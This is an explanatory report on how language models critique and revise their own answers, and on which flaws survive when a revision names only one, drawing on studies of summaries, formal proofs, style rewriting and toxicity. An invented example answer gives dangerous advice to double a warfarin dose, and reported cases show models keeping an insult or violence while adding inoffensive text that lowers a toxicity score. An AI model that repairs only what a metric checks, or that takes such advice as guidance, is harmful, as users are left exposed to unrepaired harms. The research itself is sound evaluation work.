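# What language models leave unrepaired when they revise their answers for one stated flaw

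## How does a language model critique and revise its own answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written prompt from a user or developer. Its first answer is often faulty. Researchers have found a simple way to improve it: they give the answer back to the model, ask what is wrong with it, and then ask for a rewrite. The model's account of what is wrong is called the critique, and the rewritten answer is called the revision. Developers use this technique to improve an answer before a user sees it, and to produce revisions that a model is then trained to imitate.

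Most such requests name one thing to fix, such as racist wording or slow code. The named criterion is the quality that the instruction tells the model to look for and repair. An unnamed flaw is a fault in the answer that the instruction does not mention. When the model rewrites the answer for the named criterion, it may also change other qualities, for better or worse, and such a change is a spillover. Spillover matters most when the unnamed flaw is a harm, because people can easily mistake a revised answer for a safe one.

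*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), describes the process with a medical analogy. A language model with a faulty output is the patient, a critic diagnoses the fault, and a refiner treats it. One model can fill all three roles, which is the case this report examines. The survey also separates methods that correct an answer after the model has written it, leaving the model unchanged, from methods that correct the model during training.

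### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example of correction without training. It uses self-refinement, a loop in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites its own output. The procedure needs three prompts, each containing a few worked examples.

With the first prompt the model writes a draft, y₀, for a task x. With the second, the same model receives the task and the draft and writes feedback, fb₀. The worked examples at this step show feedback that proposes a concrete action and points to the phrase or line at fault. With the third prompt the model receives the draft and the feedback together and writes a new version, y₁. The loop then goes back to the feedback step. From there on the rewriting prompt carries the whole history, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes:

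$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}},\, x,\, y_0,\, fb_0,\, \ldots,\, y_t,\, fb_t)$$

Here M is the model and p_refine is the rewriting prompt.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds in their main experiments. *RefineBench* (2025), a more recent test of refinement, has the model reply with a fixed termination word if it thinks there is "absolutely nothing left to refine", so the model can take into account any fault it notices. But if the stopping score is based on a single criterion, the loop ends once the answer meets that criterion, even if the answer has other faults.

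How much the feedback covers depends on the task. For conversation, Madaan and colleagues had the model score each reply on ten aspects, including safety. For code, they used a single question: "Why is this code slow?" One of the worked examples in their code prompt shows what such a question can miss. The original program tests whether a number n is a perfect square by trying every whole number below n. The "improved version" tries only the numbers below 1,000. It is faster and gives the same answers for small inputs, but it gives the wrong answer for a perfect square of a million or more. Although the exercise may never supply a number that large, the revision made the program less general, and the feedback question covered only speed.

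Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed and 35 successful revisions from code and mathematics tasks. In 61% of the failures the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in another 33% it put the error in the wrong place. Only 6% came from a bad rewrite after good feedback. On these figures, the feedback largely decides the result, so problems it leaves out will probably often stay unrepaired. However, in a third of the successes the model fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong, so a rewrite can go beyond its critique. These results cover only code and mathematics, and revisions of harmful content may behave differently.

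### Critique and revision under a constitution

The founding work on having a model critique and revise its harmful replies in conversation is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles that guides the model's critiques, revisions and judgements. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.

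In the researchers' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name). The program then adds a critique request to the conversation: "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". The request also lists other faults, including racism, toxicity and illegality. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program then adds a revision request, which tells the model to "remove any and all harmful" content and repeats the list of faults. The model now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The program pairs this new answer with the user's original question, leaving out the first answer and the critique.

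The result has the same form as the starting point, so the cycle can run again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt, each time drawing one principle at random from a set of 16. Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. The wifi example uses one of the broadest principles. Others are much narrower. One covers only content that is "insensitive, sexist, racist, or socially inappropriate", another only misogyny and gender bias, and another only advice that might encourage illegal or dangerous activity.

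On a plain reading, six of the 16 principles are narrow in this way, and the other ten refer to harm in general or to something nearly as wide. A single draw has a 6 in 16 chance of picking a narrow principle, and the chance that four independent draws all pick one is about 2%. Repetition therefore gives the procedure a good deal of protection, but the training data gets less of it because Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every round, including answers that had been revised only once.

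Randomly drawn principles can also conflict, so that a later revision undoes an earlier repair. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision removes the shoplifting tips and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should state clearly that theft is illegal, and the third revision adds that statement. The fourth critique, evidently written under a principle about young children, is that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, and the fourth revision removes the statement. This is only one sample, and the fourth revision doesn't restore anything dangerous.

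Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed most of the harm. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large models did about as well. A likely reason is that most of the revision requests are broad. If a request already asks the model to remove all harmful content, a weak or partial critique need not limit the revision.

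The loop is still used, sometimes without the training that originally followed it. *Statutory AI* (2026), which compares constitutional principles with legal norms as a guide for revision, applied four rounds of Constitutional AI to answers to 1,000 prompts. Two judges, meaning models that score answers, each measured a drop of at least 42 percentage points in the share of harmful answers. But a single overall verdict of "harmful" or "safe" cannot show which harms were removed from an answer that had several.

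### Prompts that narrow the repair

A developer can also deliberately limit what the model revises. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, followed the Constitutional AI method to compare two constitutions. Their program picks one principle at random, and the model must identify problems with the answer "relative to this principle" and list the changes required. They then prompt the model to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique below".

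This closes the loophole left by the broad requests of 2022. The model is given one principle when it writes the critique and is explicitly instructed to use only that critique when it revises. Some principles have little to do with harm. One favours "natural and authentic expression" over rigid structure, and the program could draw it for an answer to a prompt that researchers wrote to provoke dangerous content.

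The prompt's one safeguard is an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. This helps when the user asks for something dangerous, but much less when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer. Bell and colleagues used the same revision prompt for both constitutions, so their results cannot show how much the word "ONLY" matters. They then trained a model on the revised answers, so the effects of a narrow repair could persist beyond the original conversation.

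Other designs give the model more criteria to consider. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) includes the entire constitution in its critique-and-revision prompt and asks which principles the answer could serve better. It also asks for improvements "without over-correcting or losing the response's core value", explicitly trying to protect the parts of the answer that were already good. An earlier project, *Reflect* (2026), similarly adapted Self-Refine by adding a critique and a set of scores based on its constitution before each rewrite. Experiments would have to show whether a longer list of principles leads the model to repair more of the answer.

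### What can happen to an unnamed flaw

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, missed yesterday's tablet and asks a model what to do. The model calls the pharmacist an ethnic slur, says the pharmacist will advise ringing the clinic first, and tells the user to just take two tablets today to catch up instead. The slur is a serious flaw, and so is the advice to double the dose, which could cause bleeding. A developer then asks the model to revise the answer only for racial bias.

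Four things can happen to the rest of the answer:

- **The unnamed flaw stays.** The slur goes, and the advice to take two tablets remains.
- **The model repairs it along with the named one.** While rewriting, it also corrects the dose.
- **It gets worse.** The model deletes the whole clause that contained the slur. The mention of ringing the clinic was in the same clause, so the user loses the one useful warning.
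- **A new flaw appears.** To sound respectful, the model adds that pharmacists of all backgrounds recommend the double dose, which is false.

To compare such outcomes across experiments one needs a measure. A convenient one comes from Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, a study of how models translate ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check. They define a "responsiveness map", which gives, for each quality separately, the change in score to expect after feedback. In simplified notation, for quality i:

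$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}_i(\text{revised}) - \text{score}_i(\text{original})\right]$$

The 𝔼 stands for expected value, the average over many attempts. An average is needed because a model given the same answer and the same feedback twice may write two different revisions. In practice, researchers sample one or more revisions, score each, subtract the original score and take the mean. They can also average over many answers. A positive Δ means the quality improves on average. If i is a quality the instruction did not name, Δ measures the spillover.

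Suppose the developer samples ten revisions of the warfarin answer and scores each from 0 to 1, where 1 means the revision is free of the fault. All the numbers are invented.

| | Number of revisions | Free of bias | Medically safe | Free of invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dose advice stays | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dose advice repaired | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
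| Warning lost | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Dose advice stays, false claim added | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of the ten revisions | 10 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Expected change (Δ) | – | +0.8 | +0.12 | −0.07 |

Measured only on the named criterion, the revisions look successful, with a gain of 0.8, yet eight of the ten still tell the user to take a double dose. Adding the second column helps, but the small average gain in medical safety is a little misleading because it comes entirely from two good revisions, which outweigh two that made matters worse. An average near zero can mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out, so it helps to count the separate outcomes as well as compute Δ. The original score matters too, since a drop from 1.0 suggests a new fault, while a drop from 0.2 suggests that an old one got worse.

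Published evaluations often check only whether a revision fixed the stated flaw. *CriticGen* (2026), a system that turns detailed scoring into advice for rewriting, reports that 73.17% of its revisions improved the answer, 20.11% left it unchanged and 6.72% made it worse. This breakdown shows how often revisions did harm, which a mean would hide. But each revision was judged only on the rubric item (one entry in a list of scoring criteria) that had guided it, so an answer that got better on that item and worse on another counts as improved.

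Merging all the qualities into one score does not help much either. Zhang and colleagues had the model GPT-4.1 translate problems and proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then passed the translations, with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small model specialised in formal proof. On the miniF2F benchmark, the share of translations that Lean accepted rose by 27.87 percentage points, from 9.02%. The score for logical preservation, which measures how faithfully the formal theorem keeps the original's logic, fell by 20.39 points, from 90.16. The overall score still rose by 21.65 points, because under its formula a translation that Lean rejects scores close to zero, however faithful it is.

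This evidence comes from mathematics, with one model repairing another's work and other models judging how faithful the result was, so it offers little direct evidence about slurs or medical advice. It is still a warning for anyone who writes revision prompts, because logical preservation fell under narrow feedback even though the repair prompt explicitly asked the model to keep the formal version aligned with the original theorem and proof.

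## When feedback names one quality, what happens to the others?

The cleanest way to measure spillover is to have a model revise the same texts several times, with feedback on a different quality each time, and to score every quality after each revision. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did this with document summaries. This experiment and the others in this section, which cover formal mathematics, writing style and acronyms, concern text quality, and none of the answers was dangerous or abusive.

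### Revising summaries for one quality at a time

The summaries came from UniSumEval, a test collection that covers nine subject areas and contains the output of nine different summarising programs. Yun and colleagues scored three qualities, each as a percentage:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually correct according to the document.
- Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that appear in the summary.
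- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact.

Each revision took two steps. First, an evaluation program called FineSurE listed the summary's faults in one quality. For faithfulness it listed the sentences that contradicted the document, for completeness the missing key facts, and for conciseness the sentences with no key content. FineSurE ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with about eight billion parameters. Second, the same model received the document, the summary and the list, with instructions to reason about the feedback, suggest a fix and rewrite the summary. The instructions covered only the quality in question. Because one model both found the faults and rewrote the text, the set-up is close to self-refinement, except that other programs had written the summaries.

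FineSurE ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, for the final scores, so the judge was not the model that had written the feedback. The table shows the results, with the change from the original summaries in brackets. The last four rows show versions that used feedback on all three qualities.

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
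| Faithfulness only | 80.7* (+2.7) | 45.9 (−0.5) | 80.4* (+4.0) | 69.0* (+2.1) |
| Completeness only | 80.4* (+2.4) | 62.0* (+15.6) | 79.0* (+2.6) | 73.8* (+6.9) |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 (−1.3) | 44.2* (−2.2) | 86.3* (+9.9) | 69.1* (+2.2) |
| All three in turn, separate sessions | 78.4* (+0.4) | 51.5* (+5.1) | 84.8* (+8.4) | 71.6* (+4.7) |
| All three in turn, one conversation | 78.9 (+0.9) | 53.2* (+6.8) | 80.0* (+3.6) | 70.7* (+3.8) |
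| All three at once | 80.1* (+2.1) | 56.0* (+9.6) | 83.6* (+7.2) | 73.2* (+6.3) |
| All three at once, specially trained model | 82.7* (+4.7) | 60.0* (+13.6) | 83.4* (+7.0) | 75.3* (+8.4) |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than about one time in twenty. The drop in completeness under conciseness feedback has an asterisk, but the drops of 1.3 and 0.5 do not, so they may be noise.

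Among the three single-quality rows, each quality rose most when the feedback named it, though for faithfulness the margin was tiny. Faithfulness feedback also raised conciseness more than it raised faithfulness. A likely reason is that models often fix a false sentence by deleting it, which makes the summary more concise if the sentence was also padding.

Completeness feedback also raised the scores for faithfulness and conciseness, but these gains don't show that the model repaired any unnamed flaw. Faithfulness is the share of sentences that are true, and conciseness is the share that state a key fact, so adding a true sentence with a key fact can raise both scores even if every false sentence remains. One such addition for every eight existing sentences would take faithfulness from 78.0 to 80.4 and conciseness from 76.4 to 79.0, which are exactly the scores in the table. The exact match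 is probably luck, because the published figures are averages over summaries of different lengths and the model could also change the old sentences.

### How far the losses depend on the judge and the feedback

Yun and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judges, FineSurE running on Llama-3.1-70B and G-Eval, which has a model mark each quality from 1 to 5. Some of the smaller spillovers changed sign. Conciseness feedback lowered faithfulness by 1.3 points according to GPT-4o, but raised it by 1.9 points according to Llama-3.1-70B and by 0.20 marks according to G-Eval. Completeness feedback raised faithfulness according to GPT-4o and G-Eval, but lowered it slightly according to Llama-3.1-70B. The larger effect of faithfulness feedback on conciseness appeared only with GPT-4o.

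Two results were consistent across all three judges. Feedback on completeness made the summaries more concise, and feedback on conciseness made them less complete. By the definition used here, even a long summary is perfectly concise if every sentence contains a key fact. Human graders scored some of the summaries revised with all three kinds of feedback, but none of those revised for a single quality, so these two results come only from model judges.

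The quality of the feedback mattered too. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the lists of faults and the 8B model still did the rewriting, conciseness feedback lowered completeness by only 0.9 points instead of 2.2, and faithfulness feedback raised completeness slightly. So mistakes in the weaker lists seem to have caused some of the damage. If a list wrongly marks a sentence as padding and the model deletes it, the answer can lose a key fact. With the better lists, completeness feedback raised faithfulness by 4.7 points, slightly more than the 4.2 points from faithfulness feedback.

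### Methods that aim only at faithfulness

Much research on revising summaries has focused on factual errors, so Yun and colleagues also tested two existing methods designed only to improve faithfulness, DCR (Wadhwa et al., 2024) and ACUEval (Wan et al., 2024). Both methods started from the same summaries and used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite them.

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
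|---|---|---|---|
| ACUEval | +2.8* | −2.6* | +5.5* |
| DCR | +3.2* | −3.6* | +0.3 |

Both methods made summaries more faithful but less complete, and DCR lost more completeness than it gained in faithfulness. Yun and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which they call "overcorrection", where a model deletes a whole sentence to remove a minor error when it could have replaced the wrong phrase. If a sentence gives the right verdict in a trial but the wrong date, deleting it makes the summary more faithful but also removes the verdict.

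These figures come from a rerun with a small model, and the methods may do better in the settings their developers chose. With the same model, the simple faithfulness prompt lowered completeness by only 0.5 points. The loss therefore depends partly on how a method corrects the answer, and naming faithfulness does not by itself force a model to drop facts.

### Naming the qualities in turn or all at once

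If revising for one quality neglects the others, a possible remedy is to name them all, which Yun and colleagues tried in several ways. In one version, the model revised each summary three times in separate sessions, first for faithfulness, then for completeness, then for conciseness. Conciseness kept 8.4 of the 9.9 points it gained when it was the only quality named. Completeness kept only about a third of its gain, 5.1 of 15.6 points, and faithfulness kept almost none.

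Conciseness had an advantage because it was revised last. In each session the model was given only the current summary and feedback, so when it cut for conciseness, it had no record of why the previous session had added a fact. It could remove that fact, and no later session would restore it. When all three revisions took place in one conversation, the model had its earlier work in context, and the gains in completeness and conciseness were closer together, but the average was slightly lower.

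Yun and colleagues tested the effect of order directly by shuffling it, using the better feedback. With separate sessions, completeness reached 63.2 when it came last and 55.3 when conciseness did. Order changed the scores for the other two qualities by about 1.5 points at most, and faithfulness scored no higher when it came last than when completeness did. So the advantage of coming last depends mostly on whether the model adds facts before or after it cuts.

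Giving all the feedback in a single prompt worked better. All three qualities rose, and changing the order of the feedback moved completeness by only 1.5 points. Human graders scored this version higher than revision in separate sessions on faithfulness (84.5 against 77.3) and completeness (52.0 against 45.8), but somewhat lower on conciseness.

However, completeness rose by only 9.6 points when the feedback named all three qualities, compared with 15.6 when it named completeness alone. Feedback on completeness alone even gave a slightly higher average over the three qualities, 73.8 against 73.2, because completeness started so low and had the most room to improve. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer the narrower feedback, although its summaries scored 4.6 points lower on conciseness.

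The model with the best results, also called ReFeed, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Yun and colleagues trained on examples of reasoning from a larger model, QwQ-32B-preview. In these examples, the larger model checks whether the feedback is correct and undoes an edit if it damages another quality. They kept an example only if the revised summary was fully faithful, scored at least 50% on the other two qualities and had improved on all three. Even with a very good summary to consult, the larger model met this standard in only about 42% of its correctly formatted attempts. That figure makes the task look harder than it is, because a summary that was already fully faithful could not improve on faithfulness and so could not pass.

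Earlier work had already met the problem of balancing several qualities. In the acronym task of Self-Refine, from 2023, the feedback scored each proposed acronym on several aspects at once, including pronunciation, spelling, relation to the full title and positive connotation. Madaan and colleagues reported that quality could go up and down between rounds as one aspect improved and another declined. Their published example runs as follows:

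| Round | Acronym | Pronunciation (of 5) | Spelling (of 5) | Relation to title (of 5) | Connotation (of 5) | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USTACCSF | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | TACC-SIM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | TACCSF | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | TACC-SIMF | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 17 |

The example doesn't quite fit the description. The scores for pronunciation and spelling rise, fall and rise again together, while the other two listed aspects never change. The third round loses most of what the second had gained and improves nothing. Their remedy was to keep the version with the highest total score instead of the last one. This is sensible and easy, but it only protects qualities scored in the feedback.

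### Translating proofs into formal mathematics

As the previous section described, repairing Lean errors made some translated theorems less faithful to the originals. Zhang and colleagues also tested feedback on one quality at a time. The qualities were logical preservation; mathematical consistency, which is whether the formal theorem represents the same objects and operations as the original; and formal quality, which covers concision and internal coherence. They separately checked formal validity, meaning that Lean accepts the statement and proof.

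Four small models revised translations that two of them had produced. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the feedback and also judged the results, so the scores may favour revisions that follow its own advice. Averaging the published scores over all four models and both sets of translations gives these changes on the miniF2F benchmark, in percentage points:

| Feedback | Validity | Logical preservation | Mathematical consistency | Formal quality |
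|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical preservation | −22.6 | +1.1 | +3.2 | −6.9 |
| Mathematical consistency | −19.9 | −0.9 | +3.7 | −4.0 |
| Formal quality | −18.8 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| All dimensions together | −18.6 | −2.0 | +1.3 | −3.8 |

As with the summaries, each of the three judged qualities did best under its own feedback, but the gains were small and the loss of validity was much larger. Feedback on everything, shown in the last row, did about as much damage, which suggests that the narrow feedback was not the main cause. The model doing the revising mattered far more. When Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, revised DeepSeek-Prover's translations for logical preservation, the share that Lean accepted fell from 50.41% to 4.10%. When DeepSeek-Prover, a specialist in formal proof, revised the same translations with the same kind of feedback, the share stayed at about 51%. Most of the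 harm here came from letting a model rewrite delicate code that it could not write well. Without a comparison like the last row, it would be easy to blame that harm on feedback that names only one quality.

Feedback on every quality at once also worked less well for formal proofs than for summaries. Each of the three judged qualities scored lower under combined feedback than under feedback on that quality alone. A small model may have trouble acting on a long list of complaints about a proof, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

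Feedback on formal quality improved mathematical consistency more than direct feedback on mathematical consistency did, as measured by Cohen's d. Zhang and colleagues used this measure, which divides the average change by how much the changes vary. On miniF2F, the direct feedback gave the larger average gain, 3.7 points against 2.4, but its results varied more from model to model. On ProofNet, a harder benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, feedback on formal quality also had the larger average gain in the published scores, about 3.3 points against 2.6. One possible reason is that a judge checking whether a formal theorem is coherent has to look closely at how it defines its objects, and so may point the reviser to errors there. Similarly, in the summaries, completeness feedback from the larger model raised faithfulness slightly more than faithfulness feedback did.

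The pattern also does not fully extend to ProofNet, where feedback on logical preservation or formal quality did not, on average, raise the quality it named.

### Does it help to tell the model to change nothing else?

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested the effect of telling models to avoid spillover. They asked models to rewrite news articles, passages from novels, social media posts and television plot summaries. They measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so no judge's opinion affected the scores. A typical request was to make a text longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary.

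Their measure of side effects treats each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. Let r be the movement that the user requested and m the movement that the model made. The measure, which they call orthogonality, is the part of m that does not lie along r, as a share of the whole movement:

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert m - \text{proj}_r(m) \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert} = \sin\theta$$

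Here θ is the angle between the two movements. A score of 0 means the text moved only along the requested line, and a score of 1 means it moved only at right angles to that line. The best median in the main comparison, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Larger models were better at judging how much to change but hardly better at avoiding side effects.

This score overstates spillover in the sense used here. Each request named three of the four attributes, so a model that changed those three in the wrong proportions also scored badly, even if it left the fourth alone. Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give more direct evidence of spillover. When Llama-3.3-70B made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. Its overall error was also higher when the user wanted the two attributes to move in opposite directions (0.535)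 than in the same direction (0.404).

The prompt in the main comparison ordered the models to leave every other aspect of the text alone, even if the result sounded awkward. The score of 0.718 came despite this order. When Chang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the order on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced side effects slightly, but they remained severe. The order also seems to have made the model worse at the change the user wanted. The median error in the amount of change was 0.667 for the plain request with the order, and 0.444 for a request that dropped the order and added concrete editing suggestions. Some of that improvement must be due to the suggestions, but dropping the order also helped.

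A model that has to leave everything else alone may edit too little. In a simpler test, where each request named only one of two attributes, Llama-3.1-8B copied the source text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases. A copy has no side effects, so it improves the spillover score even though it doesn't make the requested change. Chang and colleagues then trained versions of the model with different rewards. Rewarding only the avoidance of side effects cut average orthogonality, the measure of side effects, from 0.147 to 0.025, but raised the error on the named attribute from 0.986 to 1.463. Rewarding closeness to the whole target cut that error to 0.294 and left side effects about the same, at 0.160. Anyone who measures spillover therefore has to check that the named quality improved too.

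Models can produce rewrites with fewer side effects. When Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write four versions and kept the one closest to the target, median orthogonality fell to 0.673, lower than any larger model achieved in one attempt. Further gains were small, with each doubling of the number of attempts reducing the overall error by at most 0.031. Choosing the best version also requires a way to measure every quality that matters.

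In one of their examples, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal. It added slang and filler phrases, which lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. The formula for reading difficulty counts long sentences as harder, so the story's reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although nobody had asked for a harder text.

As in that example, feedback in these experiments usually improves the quality it names more than the others. Its effect on the others depends largely on the kind of edit it prompts. Adding true, relevant sentences to a summary can raise its other scores, cutting sentences removes facts, and loosening the style makes sentences longer. A developer can predict some of these effects by asking what the model will probably add or delete to satisfy the request. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, since better feedback or a more capable reviser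 shrank some of the losses and turned a few into gains.

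## When the named flaw is a harm, do other harms stay?

Most experiments in which the named flaw is a harm deal with stereotypes or toxic language, and few examine free text that contains several harms. Many have the model choose from ready-made answers, and most use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Much of this research goes back to a 2023 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They added a one-sentence instruction to the prompt, telling the model to give an unbiased answer and avoid stereotypes. Moral self-correction means writing less biased or toxic text in response to such an instruction. Ganguli and colleagues found this ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Later researchers found it in models a third that size, so the threshold probably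 reflected how developers trained models at the time. The instruction covers every kind of bias, but it doesn't mention dangerous advice or false claims.

### Better text around the same insult

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, examined what such an instruction changes inside a model. They used Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, and three tests. In BBQ, the model chooses which of two people did something. The text doesn't give the answer, so "unknown" is correct and any other choice suggests a stereotype. In Winogender, the model chooses a pronoun for someone such as a nurse. In RealToxicityPrompts, it completes a partial sentence. Liu and colleagues repeated the instruction for five rounds on the two multiple-choice tests and ten on RealToxicityPrompts.

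On the multiple-choice tests, the first round gave the best results. The model received the instruction with the question in that round, so the improvement came from a better first answer, not from revision. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, toxicity kept falling over several rounds.

To see what had changed inside the model, Liu and colleagues examined its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a piece of text and passes to the next layer. They trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments, which gave them a direction in the space of hidden states that represents non-toxicity. They then measured how far the model's hidden states pointed from that direction, on a scale from 0 (the same direction) to 2 (the opposite direction). The instruction made a visible difference only in the later layers, and even there the scores ranged only from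 about 0.98 to 1.03. For stereotypes, they compared the hidden states with those of ten biased sentences and again found small differences.

Liu and colleagues also measured bias separately in two components of the model's layers. Attention heads carry information from one word to another, while many researchers think feed-forward layers store what a model learned in training. On the multiple-choice tests, repeating the instruction steadily reduced bias in the attention heads. Bias rose in the feed-forward layers, and by the second round it was higher than without any instruction. The team therefore proposed the "superficial hypothesis", that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better answer while the biased associations stay in place.

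The text showed a similar pattern. In 87% of 300 random examples from RealToxicityPrompts, the model tended to keep its earlier answer, including the toxic phrase, and add inoffensive text after it. In the published example, the model first writes that the goalkeeper Hope Solo called the Swedish women's team "a bunch of cowards". The second version repeats this and adds that many people found the remark toxic and that Solo has apologised. The third keeps all of this and adds a comment on her suspension.

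The phrase is a quotation in a news story, so some editors would keep it. But the example shows how adding sentences could improve a toxicity score without repairing anything, as it could with the summaries' faithfulness scores. Nothing in the model's earlier answer supported the apology, so the model may have added a false claim while leaving the insult in.

In this example, the model left the named flaw in place. A model that keeps an insult when told to avoid toxicity seems unlikely to be more careful about an unmentioned fault, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

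Liu and colleagues' evidence from hidden states is weaker than their evidence from the text. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is nearly always within about 0.03 of zero. A shift of 0.05 is therefore not obviously small. In another test, they put the correct answer into the instruction. The model then answered every question correctly, but its hidden states still registered as biased, which they took as further evidence of a shortcut. But a model probably has to represent a stereotype to answer a question about it, so the measurement may have picked up the question's topic rather than a biased judgement.

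### What later work on hidden states adds

A year later, most of the same team (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that scores improve over repeated rounds and then level off, on average within six rounds for toxicity. They argue that the instruction activates a moral concept in the hidden states, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write, so its answers stop varying. The effect depends on the latest instruction. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately became more toxic, even though the instructions before it had been moral.

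An answer that has stopped changing can still contain every flaw that the instruction didn't fix. The theory has only two concepts, moral and immoral, so it cannot describe an answer that is free of insults but still gives dangerous advice. Convergence is therefore compatible with the superficial hypothesis but doesn't test it. It suggests that repeating the same instruction many times will rarely repair what the first few rounds missed.

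Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the effect of revision more directly by having six small models complete a sentence with no instruction about toxicity and then revise the completion to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". Almost all the improvement came in the first revision. For Qwen2.5-7B, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.573 to 0.191 after one revision and to 0.154 after four.

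For each model, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the original completions from that of the revisions to get the shift caused by the revision instruction. They compared this shift with a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states for 4,000 non-toxic prompts and 4,000 toxic ones. The two pointed in similar directions, even when the steering vector came from a different collection of texts. They then added the shift to the hidden states of each model without instructing it to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the revision instruction did, at the best settings.

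This limits the superficial hypothesis by showing that the changes in hidden states are large enough to alter what the model writes. However, moving hidden states along a toxicity direction can repair toxicity alone. Lee and colleagues scored each revision on the quality its instruction named and on how well it read, but not on any other harm.

In one of their examples, the toxicity score falls almost to zero although the violence remains, so anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the harm had gone. The user supplies an opening in which the narrator punches someone's "child-sized temples" and starts to kick them. In the first completion, which scores 0.975 for toxicity, the victim ends up crumpled and sobbing on the pavement. In the revision, which scores 0.001, the narrator still punches the victim, who now recoils and kicks out in panic. The model had less freedom than usual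 to remove the violence, because it was already in the opening the model had to complete.

### One instruction and nine kinds of bias

A broad instruction about bias might repair kinds of bias that it doesn't list. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) tested three models on 2,118 BBQ questions covering nine categories of bias. Each model explained its reasoning and gave an answer. It then wrote feedback with a score of 0 or 1 on each of three points: whether the reasoning was coherent, used all the information, and avoided assumptions based on stereotypes. It revised the answer until it received full marks, up to a limit of three revisions.

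In some runs the researchers also used the sentence from Ganguli and colleagues, which names no category of bias. The feedback prompt mentioned "social stereotypes such as gender or age", but only as examples. The table shows GPT-4o-mini revising its own answers without the Ganguli sentence, so only the feedback step explicitly mentioned stereotypes. The last column shows the fall in wrong answers as a share of the original number.

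| Category | Correct before | Correct after | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 94.1% | 98.7% | 78% |
| Socio-economic status | 81.6% | 95.8% | 77% |
| Physical appearance | 76.9% | 92.9% | 69% |
| Disability | 62.9% | 85.7% | 61% |
| Sexual orientation | 81.9% | 92.6% | 59% |
| Age | 41.6% | 70.7% | 50% |
| Race or ethnicity | 92.7% | 95.9% | 44% |
| Religion | 73.7% | 84.7% | 42% |
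| Nationality | 72.2% | 83.5% | 41% |

All nine categories improved. The prompt gave gender and age as examples, but gender ranked first and age only sixth, so mentioning a category made no clear difference. This is encouraging for broad instructions, but each question involved only one kind of bias, so the model never had to repair an answer with two different harms. The right answer to every question was "unknown", so a model that had become too cautious would also have done very well.

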